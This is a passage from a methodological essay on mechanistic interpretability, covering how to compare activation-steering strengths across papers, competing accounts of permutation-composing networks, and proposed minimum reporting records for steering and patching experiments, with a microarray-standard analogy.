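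Readers can directly compare norms and cosines from two papers that study the same released weights, provided they were measured at the same site, because both papers are working with the geometry that training produced. This reasoning does not cover extending a result to another model, whose training may have produced a different geometry.

### A conversion with and without the residual norm

Suppose two papers steer different models towards refusal:

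| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 4 | 12 |
| Vector norm | 15 | 1 |
| Length added | 60 | 12 |
| Residual norm | 300 | 80 |
| Relative strength | 20% | 15% |
| Rise in refusals | 20 points | 20 points |

Paper B's steering coefficient was three times paper A's, but paper A added a vector five times as long. Relative to the residual stream, paper A's intervention was one third stronger. Paper B would need a coefficient of 0.20 × 80 = 16 to match it.

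With all these figures, a reader can tell that paper B got the same rise from a weaker intervention. That would suggest a more steerable model only if both papers also used the same questions, score and relative depth, and their models refused equally often without steering. Even then, each paper gives only one point on the curve of effect against strength. If paper A's curve is flat between 15% and 20%, its model would have gained 20 points at the lower strength too.

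Suppose paper B doesn't report its residual norm, r. The relative strength of its intervention is 12/r, which exceeds paper A's 20% only if r is below 60. Knowing the model but not the layer is little help. Gupta and Shenk measured norms from 0.7 to 93 in Llama-3.1-8B, so an added vector of length 12 could be anywhere from 13% to about 1,700% of the residual norm. The reader can still conclude that steering increased refusals in both models, but not which intervention was stronger.

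Typical values from other models don't show which paper made the larger intervention either. Suppose paper B had added a raw difference of means with a coefficient of 1 and reported no norms. In the five Qwen3 models that Wu, Zhao and Chen measured, such vectors were 12–27% as long as the residual stream, a range that extends both below and above paper A's 20%.

If the model is public and paper B names the layer, a reader can run the model and measure the missing residual norm. A missing vector norm is harder to recover, because the reader also needs the vector or the texts used to build it.

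### Three accounts of one small network

Even with matching settings, researchers may still disagree about what they found. Three groups studied small networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations. Five objects have 120 permutations, or ways to reorder them. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single one that has the same effect as applying both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues copied the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but concluded that each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a certain set of permutations, such as all those that move object 1 to place 5. In their account, the neuron adds one number for each input, and the numbers cancel if the answer is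 in the set. A neuron that fires therefore rules out its set, and the network combines many such checks to find the answer.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Swapping the components that process the two inputs cut average accuracy from 99.99% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as cancellation predicts. They also replaced the neurons' activation function, which sets negative sums to zero, with the absolute value. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. They found that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fit their own account equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

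Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly. The weights showed both the patterns from matrix representations and the grouping into sets. Neither paper, however, gave a precise account of how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues' account builds each neuron from a small collection of vectors that the permutations only shuffle among themselves. They proved that a neuron's weights for one input have this form exactly when they show both earlier patterns. The account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional matrix representation more often than another. The smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the more common one and 100 for the other.

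To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that can guarantee a minimum accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input. Across 100 networks, the program based on sets of permutations never guaranteed more than 0%. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, but almost nothing for about half of the 100. These low guarantees mean that the third account is incomplete as well, though a low guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the program may make overly pessimistic assumptions.

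Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the set-based account could not explain, and the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. The interventions could have refuted that account, but results consistent with it were only weak support.

The first two accounts cover the same networks and the same task, so mismatched settings cannot explain the dispute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls them "incomparable due to their experimental methodology" and uses the case to argue for auditing in the field. The first two papers each made a correct claim about what neurons encode, then extended it to a claim about the whole algorithm, which their evidence did not settle. The third paper made the accounts comparable by proving how the two descriptions of a neuron are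 related.

### Causal questions and human judgement

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that results are hard to compare because papers use words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" for different quantities. They want researchers to state which quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions define it and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. For example, a steering experiment can show that refusals become more common as the coefficient grows. This does not establish that the vector corresponds to a variable the model uses to decide whether to refuse, because the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

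In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence supports. The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

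If this view is right, many disputes would end once both sides wrote down their questions. This works when one paper restores clean activations and another inserts corrupted ones, because the two experiments answer different questions. For the permutation networks, writing down the questions could have shown earlier that the evidence fitted more than one algorithm, but someone still had to find the third account. It also doesn't remove chance differences, such as those Méloux and colleagues found by resampling prompts.

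The requirement for Joshi and colleagues' strictest category may be easier to meet than the category suggests. They treat "without this component, the model would have answered this prompt differently" as a counterfactual claim, which needs more than average effects over many prompts. But a researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt without the component and see whether the answer changes. The hard part is deciding what else to hold fixed, such as the output of backup heads or the scale of the next normalisation, and Joshi and colleagues do ask authors to specify this.

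Others judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, two papers are comparable if they report results on the same task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is little evidence about other tasks unless it rules out explanations that would hold only for the first. They point out that probes built on SAE features failed when the data changed.

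A more sceptical view is that the choice of intervention is arbitrary until researchers tie it to human judgements that others can reproduce. Causal methods assume well-defined variables, but no formula can define "truthfulness" or confirm that an intervention changed it. Epidemiologists have the same problem with whether obesity causes death, because the answer depends on how someone becomes obese or loses weight. Supporters of this view want researchers to define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model apply the definition, have people check a sample, and publish the whole labelling procedure.

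Suppose two papers steer the same model towards "helpfulness" with the same vector and strength. One defines helpfulness as answering the request, and the other as answering without creating legal risk for the company that runs the model. If the vector makes the model decline more medical questions, helpfulness may fall in the first paper and rise in the second. Converting units cannot reconcile these results, and a precise causal question would help only if it included the definition of helpfulness.

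Some evidence suggests that this problem affects real benchmarks. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that AxBench's judge model gave a concept score of 0, even though they matched the intended topic or came close to it. In a small trial, students rated some aspects of the answers more generously than a judge model did, but there was no clear bias between steering methods.

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for experiments with an objective score. Whether a patch raises the logit of "Paris" above that of "Rome" does not depend on how a concept is defined. Some interventions are also worse than others because they damage the model. Better labels would not have settled the dispute over permutation networks either, because everyone agreed on the right answers.

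## What should a paper report so that others can compare with it?

Two steering results can be impossible to compare because a paper omits one number, such as the norm of the residual stream, that the researchers could have measured during the experiment. Since 2024, several groups have proposed rules for evaluating and reporting interventions. Each proposal helps catch some errors, but none requires papers to report every setting needed to convert one paper's result into another's terms.

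### Measuring the effect

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) ask that an evaluation use open-ended text, account for token probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

Their tests of CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat show why the first two matter. A vector meant to make the model accept changes to its programming worked when the model chose between options A and B, but failed when the same question came without options. On a question about waiting a year for a better car, a vector for short-sightedness raised the probability of "immediate" to 0.39. Without steering, that token was not among the ten likeliest. The vector still seemed to fail, because the model sampled "latter", which also had a probability of 0.39, and answered that it preferred to wait. Another random draw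 could easily have given the short-sighted answer.

Pres and colleagues measure steering by how it changes the likelihood of prewritten continuations that match or contradict the behaviour. Where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest, the short-sightedness vector lowered the likelihood of matching continuations by 0.02 and of contradicting ones by 0.05 on their rescaled measure. A score based only on the difference between the two would have risen by 0.03. But the rescaling depends on just two extreme continuations, so one unusual text can change the whole scale. The four properties concern only the outputs, so a paper could satisfy them all and still report its steering strength only as a multiplier.

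*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas et al., 2024) proposes two measures. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that show the intended topic, and the coherence–intervention tradeoff is how text quality changes as that rate rises. Both are necessary because the success rate counts an output that only repeats "yoga" as a success for the topic of yoga.

They also compare methods by the relative size of the change, ||h′ − h|| / ||h||, instead of by coefficient. In their examples of successful yoga steering in Gemma 2 2B, the relative change was 0.6 for a steering vector and 0.9 for an SAE feature. Part of the SAE's change comes from replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, so a paper that edits activations this way should also report the relative change when it leaves every feature unchanged.

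### Ruling out other explanations

In their audit of steering across model sizes, Wu, Zhao and Chen followed four rules:

- **Held-out selection:** score the chosen neurons, directions and settings on new data, so that lucky noise does not inflate the result.
- **Comparable units:** set strength as a fraction of the residual norm, so that equal coefficients mean equal relative strength.
- **Specificity controls:** test a control concept and random vectors too, to catch a supposed Paris vector that promotes every city.
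- **Nulls with intervals:** compare the score with results for shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and give a confidence interval. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a weak effect from chance.

Their search for neurons that respond to a single concept shows the kind of error that the first and last rules catch. In one model, the best neurons had a separation d′ of about 6 on the data used to find them but about 2 on new data. On the new data, several concepts scored below the null for made-up concepts.

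Luo and colleagues give a longer protocol in SteerCheck, with a specific failure for each step to catch:

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the neutral text, number of tokens and off-target KL in advance | Comparing directions at different strengths |
| 2. Find every coefficient using neutral text alone | Tuning that favours the desired result |
| 3. Plot each direction's effect against its cosine with the steering vector | Calling a direction special when similar ones work about as well |
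| 4. Report how far controls built from the same data resemble the steering vector | Controls that retain much of the steering vector |
| 5. Report the score, accuracy, comparison with controls and effect of reversing the vector separately | Presenting success on one measure as general success |
| 6. Test directions with a known resemblance to the steering vector to see which ones the analysis detects | Treating a weak test as evidence of no effect |

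They require steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a positive claim, and steps 4 and 6 for a negative one. It makes sense to require step 4 only for a negative claim, because a control that resembles the steering vector is harder to beat, so beating it still supports a positive claim.

A paper should also report the number of controls, because it limits how small a p-value can be. Luo and colleagues first used 100 controls of each of three kinds. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so even a vector that beat every control could not have met their threshold of 0.01. With 320 controls of each kind, the smallest possible p-value was 3/321, or about 0.009.

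### A minimum record for steering

The following record draws on these proposals and on the problems found in experiments on units, layers and tuning. No published standard contains it in this form. The example, a 32-layer model steered towards polite answers, is invented.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | Difference of means from 200 pairs, read at the last prompt token, not rescaled; norm 12 |
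| Residual norm | Mean 60, standard deviation 5, over generated tokens on 500 neutral prompts |
| Layer and hook point (where the code changes the activation) | Residual stream after layer 14 of 32, counting from one |
| Token positions | Every generated token, no prompt tokens |
| Strength | Coefficient 1.5; added length 18; relative strength 30% |
| Off-target KL | 0.10, from unsteered to steered predictions, averaged over 16 tokens on the same neutral prompts |
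| Selection rule | Five layers and five nonzero strengths; most polite answers with a KL of at most 0.10, on 100 prompts |
| Result on 200 new prompts | Polite answers rose from 44 to 122: 84 became polite and 6 stopped being polite |
| Controls | 100 random-difference directions at the same layer and KL; average 52 polite answers, highest 79 |

The record also needs the full strength curve, here for the chosen layer on the 100 selection prompts:

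| Coefficient | Relative strength | Polite answers | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 21 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 30 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 20% | 47 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 64 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40% | 68 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 60% | 40 | 0.55 |

If another paper steered at a relative strength of 20%, a reader could compare its result with the 47 polite answers at that strength. The curve also shows that the KL limit determined the reported setting, since a coefficient of 2 produced more polite answers.

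A curve of effect against strength is more useful than a slope because the usable range of strengths differs between behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore multiplies each slope by the width of the usable range. A behaviour with a slope of 1 over a range of 8 changes more in total (8) than one with a slope of 2 over a range of 3 (6). Usable ranges also differ between models, so the paper compares effect sizes only within one model.

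Counting changed answers can show that an intervention was too weak to have an effect. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measured intervention strength relative to the typical difference between a model's activations for two groups of medical concepts. This difference had a norm of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B. A vector long enough to steer Qwen was only 0.02 times the typical difference in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector. At 0.55 times the typical difference, 118 answers changed and the score rose by 0.0123. If that score is accuracy, the net gain was 20 answers, with about 69 improving and 49 getting worse.

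The average residual norm is often enough, but a paper should also report the spread so that readers can tell when it isn't. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* found a standard deviation of at most 14.6% of the mean in the later layers of eight models. The spread in Gemma-2-9B is much wider, so researchers can't assume it will be small.

Some papers report enough to recover a missing relative strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) lists the steered activation's length relative to the original, R, and its cosine with the original, c, for each coefficient. The relative size of the change is

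||h′ − h|| / ||h|| = √(R² + 1 − 2Rc).

At a coefficient of 500, a single feature gave R = 1.18 and c = 0.86, while three features together gave 1.56 and 0.68. The changes were therefore about 0.60 and 1.15 times the original length. These figures are approximate because R and c are averages over tokens, but they show that two interventions with the same coefficient can produce changes of very different sizes.

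### A minimum record for patching and ablation

Patching and ablation have no coefficient, so their record (also a synthesis) focuses on the replacement and the calculation of the score:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, another prompt's activation or a fitted constant; the dataset and number of prompts behind it |
| Site | Components or connections, layers changed together and token positions |
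| Direction | Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones; for a circuit, whether the change is inside or outside it |
| Unnormalised scores | Each prompt's score before and after the intervention, and in the reference run |
| Denominator | Which two scores define 0% and 100%, and what happens to prompts where they are close |
| Averaging order | Mean of ratios or ratio of means, with the spread over prompts |
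| Later normalisation | Whether its scale is recomputed or kept fixed |

The unnormalised scores are the most valuable thing to report, because readers can calculate any of the usual percentages from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines recovery from patching as an average of ratios, but also mentions a newer measure that is always between 0 and 1. Publishing the scores would let readers check how much the choice of measure affects the results. For 500 prompts and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, there would be 146 scores per prompt, or 73,000 in all, which fit in a small file.

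Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit that depends on such data. A study claims to identify the components a medical model uses to label heart attack symptoms as urgent. Its prompts are sound and its results are reproducible, but it scores only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors calculate the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components have no effect or a negative one. This can happen if patching takes probability from unrelated words. For example, if "urgent" and "non-urgent" both rise from 20% to 40%, the reported score doubles but the logit difference stays at zero.

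### What toolkits and benchmarks already record

Software could fill in much of the steering record automatically. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) is an open-source library of steering methods. Its settings for CAA include the multiplier, layer, token positions, source of the vector and whether to scale the vector to length one. It can also test a range of strengths and plot the desired effect against text quality.

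Miehling and colleagues' list of settings omits the residual norm and off-target KL. Their example steers Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 15 with a multiplier of −10, but leaves the scaling option at its default. The addition has length 10 if the toolkit scales the vector to unit length, but 50 if it doesn't and the vector has norm 5. The example also applies the vector to "all" tokens, although the paper describes CAA as steering only those after the prompt. The toolkit already has access to the activation it changes, so it could save the norms of the activation and the addition with little overhead.

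Benchmarks make comparison easier by fixing some settings for everyone, as MIB does for circuits and AxBench does for steering. RAVEL, another benchmark listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, swaps activations between inputs to test whether a method has found the features of a given concept. Each benchmark fixes settings only for its own tasks.

General conference checklists help less. One includes a question about whether a paper specifies its data splits and hyperparameters and how the researchers chose them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "NA" because the work involved no model training. A steering paper could give the same answer without reporting the layer and strength of its intervention.

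### Auditing and the example of microarrays

Lan and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit interpretability studies. They suggest a standard for reporting interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a format that lets an auditor recalculate the results. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and use these to develop guidelines. They also want software that traces the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, so that readers can see which other claims are in doubt when one fails.

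One precedent for a reporting standard comes from biology. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, researchers began to worry in the early 2000s about how many parameters affected the results and how rarely anyone compared studies. In 2001, a group of them published MIAME, the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, which lists what a paper must provide so that others can interpret its results unambiguously. In 2002, *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* agreed to require it.

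Brazma (2009) reports in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* that, by 2009, most scientific journals required the MIAME standard and the main data repositories supported it. This wide adoption shows that a young field can agree on what to report while its methods are still developing. It does not prove that results became easier to compare, and Brazma also discusses where the standard failed.

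Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". An automated review in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) shows how an individual check can mislead. A circuit study passed the check for whether it had carried out all five steps of its plan, but failed the other four, including the one that compared its conclusions with its results. Its write-up said that the results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the baseline.

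Authors can also meet a reporting requirement with boilerplate. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, acknowledge this risk in their own proposal, which would have authors number the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one and explain what would change if it failed. They want reviewers to judge the substance of these statements. Their main evidence of a gap in reporting is that none of ten papers had a section on these assumptions. A second audit found none in 30 papers, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text.

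### Cost, timing and the missing neutral unit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges that its broad evaluation, which includes tests with human readers, could require too many resources for large studies. But the items in the minimum record differ greatly in the effort they require. Researchers can measure both norms while running the experiment, and can describe the layer, positions and selection rule in a few sentences. Strength curves and controls need many more runs. A full map of side effects takes far more computation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* needed about 128,000 generated texts per model, each scored for 67 behaviours. Every paper should therefore report the items that take little effort, while the number of controls can depend on the claim.

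Checking other people's work may also become easier. In *Mechanist* (2026), three AI systems attempted to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, and human experts and AI judges scored the reliability of the attempts.

A second objection is that early standards could discourage new methods or quickly become outdated. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general approaches such as steering and patching are likely to last. The microarray standard supports this reply, because its developers proposed a new version for sequencing when sequencing began to replace microarrays. Standards can also exempt some work. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that one genomics journal would require MIAME unless researchers used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for deeper study. Interpretability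 could similarly exempt exploratory sweeps and require the full record only for the components or vectors that a paper makes claims about.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* had no neutral unit for comparing additive methods with others, and this problem is harder to overcome. Papers can report the measured change ||h′ − h|| / ||h|| alongside each method's own setting, so that a reporting standard doesn't have to choose a unit. But equal changes can have unequal effects. Also, if two papers measure off-target KL on different texts, their figures aren't comparable, even with complete records. A shared public set of neutral prompts, with a fixed number of tokens, would make the KL figures comparable for papers that use the same model.
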